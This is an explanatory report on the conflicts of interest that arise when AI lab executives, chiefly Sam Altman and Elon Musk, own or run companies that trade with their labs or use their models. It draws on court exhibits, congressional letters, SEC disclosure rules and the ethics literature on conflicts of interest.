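# Conflicts of interest when AI labs deploy models in companies their executives own

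## What the conflict is and which judgments it can bend

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop large AI models. Some of their leaders also own, chair or run other companies, and some of those companies buy from the lab, sell to it or use its models. Such a leader helps decide what the lab says about its models and how it handles their dangers, while part of his or her wealth depends on how a customer or supplier fares. Lawyers and medical ethicists call this a conflict of interest. People in medicine have debated the concept since the 1980s and have done much of the careful work on defining it.

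The best documented case in AI concerns Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In May 2026, lawyers for Elon Musk, who was suing Altman and OpenAI, showed a California court a list of Altman's investments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), the list included more than $2 billion of holdings in companies that had done business with OpenAI. One of them was Retro Biosciences, an anti-ageing drug company with which OpenAI has developed a protein model. Musk lost the case (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*), but the list is still useful because it gives dollar values for interests that outsiders could previously only guess at.

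### The definition

Discussions of conflicts of interest usually start with the distinction between primary and secondary interests that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson drew for doctors and medical researchers. A primary interest is whatever a professional role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. A secondary interest is anything else the professional may want, most obviously money. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, Spevick, 2003). For an AI lab, the primary interests include making true statements about what a model can do and sound decisions about its dangers. An executive's shares in another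 company are a secondary interest.

The Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies, built its 2009 report on the same distinction. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, so a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest ever sways anyone. Most secondary interests, such as wanting a return on an investment, are legitimate. Saying that someone has a conflict therefore describes the person's situation. Once a stake has distorted a decision, the committee puts the matter in a different category, such as misconduct or kickbacks, which calls for different procedures.

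People who rely on the judgment of someone with a conflict of interest have no way to verify the common reply that money would never influence it, even if it is true. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) points out that motives are mixed, that an inquiry into them would be intrusive, and that decision makers do not always know their own. A more careful reply is to ask critics to judge the decision and ignore the finances, but this works only where critics can check the decision in time. Most readers of a lab's announcement cannot rerun an experiment that used an unreleased model, and by the time somebody can, the announcement may already have persuaded people.

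The legal scholar Marc Rodwin objects that Thompson's wording strays from established legal usage and could make every source of bias, including a scientist's attachment to a theory, count as a conflict of interest. The legal definition he defends in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* requires both an obligation to serve a party or perform a role and incentives or divided loyalties that encourage a breach of it. A chief executive plainly owes the lab loyalty when it signs a contract, but it is much less clear whether he has a legally enforceable duty to give the public an accurate account of a model. Thompson's version covers both cases because it starts from the purpose of the role. Rodwin's concern about breadth still matters, since almost everyone at a lab hopes its models will succeed, and if that hope counted as a conflict, almost everyone there would have one. A shareholding in an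 outside company is a narrower interest, and outsiders can quantify it.

Some conflicts are also more serious than others. The National Academies committee would first assess how likely undue influence is, based on the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. It would then assess how serious the harm could be, based on what is at stake, how many people a bad decision would affect, and how accountable the decision maker is. A lab's chief executive with a large, long-held stake has a serious conflict by nearly all of these measures.

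### How a lab can help a venture

Here, an executive's venture means a company outside the lab that one of the lab's leaders owns in part, controls or runs. The lab can help the venture by training a custom model for it, or by letting it use a new model earlier than its competitors or with fewer restrictions. The lab can also invest in it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced its backing for Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that Altman helped to establish. He sits on its board but owns no shares, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), so any conflict there comes from his position. The lab can also buy from the venture, as OpenAI has arranged to do with Helion, a fusion company of which Altman owns about a third. Finally, the lab can publicise the venture's results, which is the easiest kind of help to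 overlook because it costs almost nothing and need not involve a contract.

Some of this help is a related-party transaction, meaning a deal between a company and its own directors, officers or major owners, or businesses in which they have an interest. *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations generally known as Item 404, sets a more exact test. A company that files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a major shareholder or a close relative of one has a direct or indirect material interest. It must name the person and give the approximate dollar value of the deal and of the person's interest in it.

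Item 404 covers only some conflicts of interest. Under the rule, a person has no indirect material interest if their only link to the other company is a seat on its board, a holding of less than 10% (counting shares held by relatives and other related persons), or both. An executive with 9% of a $3 billion venture, a stake of $270 million, could fall outside the rule, while one with 12% of a $2 million venture could fall within it. The rule is also hard to apply to an admiring announcement or a relaxed safeguard, because neither has an obvious price. It has not yet produced any public disclosures about OpenAI, which filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company will not list before 2027.

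### Four judgments

An executive's stake in a company could bias the lab's judgments about whether to make a deal with it, on what terms, what to claim about the model, and what to decide about safety. It helps to consider these judgments separately, because a precaution that protects one may not protect another.

Whether a company makes a deal depends heavily on who proposes it. Altman, a Helion shareholder, testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and that he vouched for the deal. Rival energy companies had no shareholder in his position. Employees also respond to what they know about the boss's investments. When Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest in Helion, the staff who reviewed the idea doubted the technology, and some avoided the internal channel set up to discuss it because they feared their messages could become evidence in court, according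 to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Business Today. OpenAI eventually declined to invest, so Altman's stake did not decide the outcome, but a company needs sceptics to put their doubts in writing if it is to weigh a proposal properly.

Besides the price, a lab that works with a drug company must settle how much computing time and how many engineers it will commit, who owns any discoveries, and whether it may do the same work for a competitor. If a mid-level manager negotiates these terms with a company in which the lab's chief executive holds shares, the manager may accept the first reasonable offer, since bargaining hard with the boss's company has little career benefit. This can happen even if the executive says nothing and doesn't know about the talks.

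Capability claims, meaning public statements of what a model can do or has achieved, leave the most room for discretion. The National Academies committee observes that the lead investigator in a drug trial makes many partly hidden choices about which patients to admit, which outcomes to count, which side effects to attribute to the drug and which statistics to run. People who test a model similarly choose the tasks, the baseline for comparison, the number of attempts and the definition of a failure. If a research team runs two experiments with the venture, one with striking results and one with unremarkable results, and publishes only the first, readers will think too highly of the model and the venture even if every sentence it publishes is true.

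Safety judgments are decisions about how dangerous a model is, what safeguards it needs and who may use it. For example, a biology company might want a version of a model that answers questions about viruses that the public version refuses. Someone at the lab must then decide whether the company's own controls are good enough. A reviewer who knows that the lab's chief executive owns part of the biology company could approve a borderline case, or drop a test that would delay the work by a month. This example is hypothetical, and outsiders would probably not hear of a real case. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A bad decision could also harm people who have no dealings with either company.

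A deal and its terms are set out in a contract, which a board can read and approve. Claims and safety decisions come from many small choices by many employees, and a reviewer trying to reconstruct those choices would often find few written records.

### What a stake is worth

Retro shows how large the incentive can be. Reuters reported from the court exhibit that Altman's stake was worth $258 million on December 31, 2025, and that he holds no direct equity in OpenAI. If Retro's shares rose by 10%, he would gain

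0.10 × $258 million = $25.8 million.

An equal rise in OpenAI's shares would bring Altman very little. He described his exposure to OpenAI, through an old investment by the startup incubator Y Combinator, as a "tiny, tiny sliver". His OpenAI salary in 2024 was $66,000, so the gain on Retro would equal about 390 years of pay, but less than 1% of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. It is debatable which comparison better indicates how tempting the gain would be, and Altman himself says there is nothing more he wants to buy. The possible gain gives him an incentive but is not evidence about anything he has done.

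The $258 million is also an estimate, because Retro is a private company whose shares have no daily market price. Publicity is arguably more important for such a company, because its value depends on what the next investors believe. A single trial can also make a small biotechnology firm very valuable or worthless. Helion has already cited its OpenAI power contract in talks with prospective investors, according to Business Today. A 10% fall in Retro's value would cost Altman the same $25.8 million, so a shareholder has as much reason to keep a disappointing result quiet as to announce a good one.

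Suppose an executive owns a share *a* of the venture and a share *b* of the lab. If a decision changes the venture's value by *V* and the lab's by *L*, the executive's wealth changes by *aV* + *bL*. For example, if the lab overpays the venture by $30 million, *V* is +$30 million and *L* is −$30 million. An executive who owns a third of the venture and none of the lab gains $10 million. An executive who owns a third of each gains nothing, and so has no financial incentive to overpay.

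Altman now calls his decision not to take OpenAI equity a mistake, and the algebra supports him on pricing but not on capability claims. An exaggerated claim can raise both *V* and *L*, so an executive who owns shares in both companies gains on both holdings. Skipping a safety test to release a model sooner can have the same effect.

### Disclosure, recusal and independent evaluation

Disclosure means telling those who rely on a judgment about the interests of those who made it. In law, Rodwin explains, its purpose is to let a client respond to an adviser's conflict by leaving, insisting that the adviser give up the conflicting activity, or taking other precautions. Who receives the information therefore matters. Some of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Altman in November 2023 felt that, without proper disclosures, they could not assess how he might gain from the company's deals.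 Disclosure to the board would have met that complaint, but it would not have informed readers of OpenAI's announcements.

Recusal removes a conflicted person from a decision but leaves their stake in place. When Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, he wrote in a post quoted in Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* that he would still have a financial interest and so would "still be recused from negotiations". Asked in court what recusal had meant in practice, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", the technology news site GeekWire reported. Those are two of the four judgments. Recusal from them may be nearly enough for a power supplier like Helion, since OpenAI has few claims to make about its models on Helion's behalf. It is less likely to be enough for Retro, where the news is how well the model performed.

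Independent evaluation is testing by people who have no stake in the result and do not need the developer's permission to publish. A lab's internal safety team does not qualify because it has a stake in the result, and neither does a contractor whose report the lab may suppress. The National Academies committee accepts outside review as a safeguard only if the reviewers are effective and have no conflicts of their own.

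### The case for letting executives keep their stakes

An executive who has backed a company for ten years knows its science, staff and weak points better than a procurement department could. The stake may also be why the lab hears of a good partner early, and it gives the executive a strong reason to support the project through its slow middle years. Altman has invested in Helion since the mid-2010s, including $375 million in 2021. He also led talks on a content deal with Reddit while he held shares in it, and testified that OpenAI's board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. Rules that ignore such benefits have a drawback. Fung and Thompson, writing about public officials, warn that regulation can miss dangerous conflicts but can also catch harmless ones, typically because regulators underestimate the harm a ban does.

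Both medicine and law leave room for this argument. Thompson allows that the discoverer of a treatment, who also holds the patent, may have to help design the trial for its results to be valid. Company law now allows a deal between a company and its own leaders if an independent board knows of the conflict, approves the deal and finds it fair. According to Rodwin, this is acceptable because the party at risk can protect itself. A board can protect the company over price and partners, but the people who rely on a capability claim or a safety judgment have no board to consent for them.

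The executive's knowledge is also a reason to consult him, but not necessarily to let him decide. Thompson describes a middle course in which the patent holder steps down as principal investigator but still advises on dosage. Similarly, a lab executive could brief colleagues on the venture's science and leave decisions about the price, the announcement and the safeguards to people who do not report to him. This is hard to arrange for a chief executive, because nearly everyone at the company reports to him.

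## OpenAI's dealings with companies Sam Altman part-owns: court exhibits and official letters

Altman testified in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, had sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a largely commercial company. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's investments in nine companies, with the value of Altman's holdings on December 31, 2025. GeekWire reported that Molo was arguing that Altman had used his position at OpenAI to make his own investments more valuable.

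The table below separates deals in which OpenAI was buying something, such as chips or data, from deals in which the other company was using OpenAI's models. In the second kind, Altman stood to gain if people thought well of the models. The table's values come from Reuters, which reported none for the last four companies. The descriptions of the deals come from trial coverage and, for Stripe, Reddit, Formation Bio and Software Applications, from the companies' own announcements. The Humane entry relies on Musk's complaint as summarised in Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an anonymous online dossier.

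| Company | Altman's stake, December 31, 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI | Does it use OpenAI's models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 about future energy | Not under these agreements; OpenAI is a prospective customer |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Handles payments for OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its products | Yes; OpenAI is also a customer |
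| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Joint work on a protein model | Yes |
| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal | No; OpenAI is the customer |
| Reddit (online forums) | None, after a sale | $200 million data deal in 2024 | For some features; OpenAI is mainly the customer |
| Formation Bio (drug development) | Not reported | Joint project on drug-development software | Yes |
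| Humane (AI devices) | Not reported | Planned to run its devices on OpenAI's software | Yes, according to the complaint |
| Software Applications (AI software) | Not reported | OpenAI bought the company in 2025 | Unclear; OpenAI was the buyer |
| Lattice (staff management software) | Not reported | Not reported | Unclear |

The four stakes with a reported value add up to about $2.6 billion, and Helion accounts for roughly two-thirds of that.

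### Companies that use OpenAI's models

Formation Bio, formerly Trialspark, develops drugs and tries to speed up clinical trials with software. In May 2024 it announced a joint project with OpenAI and the French drugmaker Sanofi to build AI software for drug development. Sanofi would supply data, OpenAI would supply models and help adapt them, and Formation Bio would supply engineers. How useful such software is depends heavily on the model inside it, and Formation Bio appeals to investors partly through the idea that AI can bring drugs to patients sooner.

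Suppose the partners reported that the software had halved the time needed to recruit trial patients. The news would help OpenAI sell models to other drug companies and raise the value of Altman's shares in Formation Bio. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know which trials the partners had counted and how long recruitment would have taken without the software. Sanofi's involvement offers some protection, because a large drugmaker will probably notice if it is paying for software that doesn't work. But Sanofi has much less reason to publish a disappointing result, because it has announced the project to its own shareholders.

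Altman's $633 million stake in Stripe is larger than his $258 million stake in Retro, but it probably creates a weaker conflict of interest. OpenAI and Stripe announced in March 2023 that Stripe would collect payments for ChatGPT subscriptions and would use GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in its own products. Stripe processes payments for a very large number of businesses, so one customer or one AI feature is unlikely to change its value much. A single announcement could affect the value of a small biotechnology company like Retro far more.

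Humane made a wearable AI device that was to run on OpenAI's software. According to Ithildin, Musk's complaint alleges that Altman invested in Humane in 2020 and that holding companies he controls own 15% of its equity, more than any of the founders. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the figure is right, Altman had more to gain from the device's success than any of the people who designed it.

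### Reddit and Cerebras

OpenAI and Reddit made their deal in May 2024, shortly after Reddit went public. Entities affiliated with Altman, including venture capital funds, owned 8.7% of Reddit before the listing, according to Fortune's *How Much Is OpenAI Billionaire Sam Altman Worth* (2024). This was more than twice co-founder Steve Huffman's stake. Reuters put Altman's holdings at more than $600 million on the first day of trading.

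Molo told Altman that he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations with Reddit. Altman replied that other people had been in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He also testified that the deal came out of mediation, after a threat of legal action. This helps his case a little, since OpenAI may have needed an agreement with Reddit regardless of who owned its shares, but it does not explain the price.

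The payment itself was a small part of what Altman could gain. Even if all $200 million had been profit for Reddit, the share belonging to an 8.7% owner would have been

0.087 × $200 million = $17.4 million.

A 3% rise in Reddit's share price would have added slightly more, about $18 million, to a $600 million holding. The market's reaction to the deal could therefore easily have mattered more to Altman than its terms. He had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025, so a list of his holdings on December 31 of that year doesn't show how large this conflict was when the companies signed.

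It would be a mistake to rank these conflicts by the size of the contracts. OpenAI's $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras is the largest on the list with a reported price, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. If the deal had tripled the value of his shares, he would have gained $6.4 million, about a quarter of what he would gain from a 10% rise in the value of his Retro stake.

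### Helion

Helion, based in Everett, Washington, hopes to make electricity from nuclear fusion. No one has yet shown that this can be done at a profit, and Helion has no revenue. Altman is a friend of its founders and recruited the company into Y Combinator. In 2015 he made his first investment in Helion and became chairman of its board. In 2021 he invested $375 million, most of a $500 million funding round.

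Altman testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power, and that he had been doing this while he chaired Helion's board. He was therefore responsible for both buying electricity at OpenAI and selling it at Helion when he suggested Helion to OpenAI's board in late 2022.

OpenAI and Helion made their first agreement in 2024. Altman said that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. OpenAI has never bought or received any power from Helion, and Altman described the agreement as giving it the opportunity to do so in the future. The companies made a second agreement in March 2026, the month he left Helion's board. He testified that he knew about it but was not familiar with the details. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI and had left the board so that the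 two companies could explore future partnerships.

Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. The figures come from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in a letter to Altman from the US House Oversight Committee (2026). OpenAI declined, but the proposal shows how a fairly small investment can greatly affect the value of an executive's stake.

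Helion's previous valuation was $5.4 billion. GeekWire gives the value of Altman's stake as about $1.65 billion, or 31% of the company. If OpenAI had been the only new investor and the $35 billion included its money, it would have received about 1.4% of Helion, leaving Altman with about 30%:

0.30 × $35 billion = $10.5 billion.

He would have gained nearly $9 billion on paper from a $500 million investment, because investors and journalists usually value a private company by applying the price of its newest shares to all the older ones.

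The paper gain overstates what OpenAI could have lost. If Helion's shares had become worthless, OpenAI would have lost $500 million, and the 30% owner's share of that cash would have been $150 million. Altman also could not have sold his whole stake at the new price. But even without a sale, the high valuation could have helped Helion raise more money while giving up fewer shares, and made it easier for Altman to borrow against his stake.

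### Would OpenAI have dealt with Helion anyway?

Court exhibits and testimony can show that Altman owned about a third of Helion, when the companies signed agreements, and roughly what he proposed, but not what OpenAI would have done if its chief executive had owned none of Helion. Answering that requires some evidence of how people without his stake treated the company.

Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Helion's first commercial plant, starting in 2028, so Altman was not the only buyer who saw promise in the technology. But Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest investors and a longstanding partner, and it may have given weight to Altman's opinion. Stenlund (2026) reports in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* that the US government plans to put $175 million into Helion through a Commerce Department research programme, the department's largest commitment to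 any fusion company so far. This is also imperfect evidence of Helion's promise, because the company's backers include people with connections to President Trump.

Both examples make it more plausible that an OpenAI with no conflict of interest would have wanted an option on Helion's power, which probably cost it little. They are weaker evidence about the proposed investment. In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round*). This was almost three times the earlier valuation but less than half the $35 billion in Altman's proposal. The gap suggests that OpenAI would have paid a high price, though the proposal may have come with a power contract or other conditions that made the shares worth more.

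OpenAI's internal records would be more useful than any of this because they could show which other energy suppliers the staff considered, what those suppliers offered and who drew up the shortlist. A contract on similar terms with a fusion company that Altman did not own would be good evidence that his stake made no difference. But even full records might not settle the matter if employees never suggested an alternative because they knew which company Altman preferred.

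### Interests missing from the list

The exhibit covered companies that Altman held shares in and that had already dealt with OpenAI. Merge Labs, the brain-computer interface company, is not among the nine because Altman reportedly has no shares in it, though he sits on its board and still has reason to want it to succeed.

Stoke Space, a rocket maker in Kent, Washington, is also missing. Altman invests in it through his family office, and in the summer of 2025 he approached it about working with OpenAI on data centres in space, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by GeekWire. Even without a contract, such an approach can take up months of a lab's staff time and lead other investors to think the company is worth watching.

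Musk's complaint also alleges that in 2019 Altman caused OpenAI to sign a $51 million deal for chips from Rain AI, a startup in which he had a significant interest. Like the allegations about Humane, this one was not tested at trial.

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies under OpenAI's name, but for some years Altman was its legal owner. When he gave up control in April 2024, OpenAI said that the arrangement had been temporary and that he had not profited from it. He may have had no financial interest in the fund, since legal ownership does not necessarily bring a share of the gains. But the person who controls a fund influences which startups get money, and OpenAI might then give the same startups early access to its models.

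Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, also holds stakes in two startups that Altman has backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the House committee's letter. If Altman withdraws from a decision about a company in that fund, Brockman is an obvious person to take over, but he would have a conflict too. His stake in OpenAI is much larger, at nearly $30 billion according to a Reuters report cited in the letter. A deal that hurt OpenAI to help one of Altman's companies would therefore usually be bad for Brockman, but a flattering claim about a model could help both his OpenAI stake and his Altman-linked investments.

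### What the directors knew in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign. A catalogue of trial exhibits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, includes the board's announcement of the dismissal.

The directors dismissed Altman partly because they knew so little about his investments, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in the House committee's letter. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the Startup Fund, even while he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, also reports her allegation that he repeatedly gave the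 board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

Toner did not connect the safety allegation to any of Altman's investments, and there is no evidence that he misled the board to protect one. Her account is relevant because the directors depended on Altman for information about both his outside interests and the company's safety work. A board in that position cannot easily tell whether those interests have affected the safety work.

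OpenAI answered that an independent review had examined the dismissal. The review found that the board had not acted out of concern about safety, security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and partners. Meyer quotes this as a rebuttal. The statement weighs against treating safety as the cause of the dismissal, but it does not mention the chief executive's outside investments, so it leaves Toner's claim about the fund unanswered.

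After Altman returned, a new board set up an audit committee to review possible conflicts involving directors and officers. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, testified at the trial that Altman had been "transparent" and had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. Taylor joined the board after Altman's dismissal, so his testimony and Toner's complaint could both be accurate. Altman may have disclosed more once the directors had a procedure for asking.

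### The letters from Congress and the states

The House committee wrote to Altman on May 8, 2026, four days before his testimony. Its chairman, the Republican James Comer, said the committee was investigating whether executives use money from nonprofit organisations to inflate the value of companies they have invested in. OpenAI began as a charity, and its nonprofit arm still owns about a quarter of the business, so an investment that benefited Altman at OpenAI's expense would also have cost the charity money.

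Comer asked for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or a colleague responsible for the audit committee. He also requested all documents about the audit committee since 2015 and every conflict-of-interest policy for directors and officers. The deadline was May 22. Comer did not demand testimony from Altman himself in the letter, although The Decoder reported that Comer's committee had.

The letter adds little evidence of its own, because its account of Altman's investments comes almost entirely from Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. The documents Comer requested could be more useful. The audit committee's papers might show which deals the committee examined, what it knew about Altman's stakes, and whether it ever rejected or changed a deal. Comer did not ask about OpenAI's safety decisions or its claims about its models.

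On the day Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They came from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. They were concerned about state pension funds, many of which buy whatever companies are in a stock market index. The attorneys general argued that these funds would become "forced buyers" of OpenAI soon after it listed. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports that they asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely and make sure that conflicts of interest and deals with executives appeared in the public record.

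This argument for disclosure is reasonable but limited. A fund that follows an index generally can't sell a company's shares over its conflicts of interest, as an ordinary investor can, so disclosure would help the fund's members mainly if regulators, journalists and other shareholders put pressure on the company. The SEC declined to comment on the letter, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law. In court, Altman rejected the accusation of self-dealing and said he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in.

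### The verdict

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had brought both of his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

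Musk and OpenAI disputed when the three-year limit for a claim of breach of charitable trust had begun. Musk sued in August 2024. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its limits on profits. The jury agreed with OpenAI.

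William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called this a substantive decision because, in his view, Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. Neither the jury nor the court decided whether Altman had acted properly over his investments in Helion and Reddit. Even a full verdict might not have done much to answer that question, because both of Musk's claims were about what had happened to the charity, and the jurors could have decided them without judging whether OpenAI paid Reddit a fair price.

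Molo said that he planned to appeal. But the judge said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Appeal courts are usually reluctant to overrule a jury on questions of fact, such as when Musk learned of a change, because the jury heard the witnesses. A successful appeal would reopen the dispute about the charity, but would not necessarily lead to a ruling on any of the nine companies.

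### OpenAI's stock market filing

The next substantial set of documents is likely to come from OpenAI. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the form companies use to register shares for public sale in the United States. It said that it had not decided when to list and that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September, Altman cited unfinished safety work as a reason to wait, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). By December, OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

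A confidential filing lets the SEC's staff comment on a draft before investors can read it. OpenAI must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The published version must describe related-party transactions under Item 404. For a first sale of shares, the rule covers roughly the previous three years, which includes the agreements OpenAI made in 2024.

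Helion should appear if the agreements involve more than $120,000, because Altman's stake is far above the 10% threshold. The $200 million Reddit deal might not appear, because the rule would not treat Altman as having a material interest if his only link to Reddit was the 8.7% held by entities affiliated with him and other OpenAI insiders did not own enough to bring the total to 10%. The same exception probably covers Cerebras, since $3.2 million is less than 10% of any company worth more than $32 million. It could also cover Merge Labs if Altman's only link is his board seat.

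Item 404 would not require OpenAI to report the $500 million investment in Helion that it turned down, because the rule applies to transactions that have taken place or that a company currently proposes. OpenAI also would not have to say how it chose the results it published about Retro or Formation Bio. It would have to describe a contract with either company if the amounts and Altman's stake were large enough, and investors could then at least compare the contract's date with those of the announcements.

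## Other labs whose leaders run or own the companies that use their models: company filings

OpenAI has not yet published its prospectus, but SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI lab xAI, published one in May 2026, and Anthropic followed in October. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also runs Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Both companies belong to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Altman's conflicts come mainly from shares, which he could sell. At these other labs, the conflict often comes from a leader's job or control of a company, so selling shares would do less to remove it.

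### Musk's companies

Musk started xAI in 2023 while he was chief executive of Tesla. He later merged X, formerly Twitter, into xAI, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) recounted when SpaceX published its prospectus. Musk runs both SpaceX, which now makes xAI's chatbot, Grok, and Tesla, which offers Grok in its cars.

If a chatbot distracted drivers or gave them wrong information, a carmaker that had licensed it from an unrelated lab could demand changes, switch to a competitor or warn other buyers. A Tesla manager who did so would be criticising another of Elon Musk's products. Suppose an xAI engineer wanted another month to test a new version of Grok, but Tesla had already told customers when to expect it. Safety staff at an unrelated carmaker might side with the engineer, and their chief executive might listen. At Tesla, the disagreement would go to Musk whichever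 company raised it.

In the deals with a published price, Tesla is mostly the seller. Electrek (2026) reported from the prospectus that xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mainly Megapack batteries for its data centres, and another $34 million in the first two months of 2026. SpaceX bought $144 million from Tesla in 2025, up from $4 million in 2024. The two 2025 figures add up to $650 million, which matches the total in Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* for that year's transactions among SpaceX, Tesla, xAI and X.

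This is a small amount for Tesla, since $650 million would be about 0.7% of its sales. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) puts SpaceX's 2025 revenue at $18.67 billion and Tesla's at five times as much. The amount matters more to xAI, whose $506 million of purchases equals about 60% of the first-quarter 2026 revenue of SpaceX's AI unit, which includes X.

Musk holds shares on both sides of these deals. Suppose he owned 40% of SpaceX and 15% of Tesla (figures chosen only for illustration), and Tesla charged SpaceX $100 million too little for batteries. He would gain

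0.40 × $100 million − 0.15 × $100 million = $25 million,

and Tesla's other shareholders would lose $85 million. If Tesla charged too much, he would lose and they would gain. Tesla also sells Megapacks to power companies, so an auditor could at least compare prices.

No such comparison exists for the companies' joint projects, Terafab (a planned chip factory) and Macrohard (an AI software project). According to Electrek, SpaceX describes both as being in "very early stages", with nothing final on money, intellectual property or commitments. If Tesla's engineers help to build an AI system that SpaceX ends up owning, it will be very hard to work out afterwards what Tesla should have received for their work.

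In January 2026 Tesla also agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. This gives Tesla's shareholders a small share of any gain from Grok's good reputation, which may make them less inclined to question a flattering claim about it. The largest commitment Reuters found in the prospectus is $20 billion of lease obligations for AI infrastructure, involving xAI and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. That is about 30 times the year's purchases, although such leases usually run for several years.

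Item 404, the disclosure rule for related-party transactions, requires a company to describe how it approves such deals and to identify any that bypassed the process. It does not require the company to prove that a price was fair or that anyone looked at other suppliers. It also would not cover a decision to relax Grok's safeguards for drivers.

### The shareholder suit over xAI

Staff and ideas can move from one company to another without any contract to disclose. Tesla shareholders, including a Rhode Island public pension fund and an Ohio union pension fund, filed three lawsuits in Delaware in 2024. They claimed that Musk had redirected Tesla's money and staff to his other companies, including xAI and X, and that Tesla's board had done nothing to stop him, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026). They also accused him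 of selling Tesla shares on inside information.

These were derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. If the claim about xAI is right, Tesla may have lost an AI business it could have built itself. That harm could be much greater than the harm from an overpriced batch of batteries, and it would be harder to measure because nobody knows what a Tesla AI lab would have been worth.

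On April 13, 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed all three suits without deciding whether Musk had harmed Tesla. Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, and one of its bylaws now requires shareholders to bring derivative suits there. David wrote that she would not "second-guess Tesla stockholders' chosen forum" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*, 2026). She applied the bylaw even though the disputed conduct came before the move (Jarvis, *Tesla Wins Chancery Suit Dismissal After Move To Texas*, 2026). On May 13, the investors asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the case (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026).

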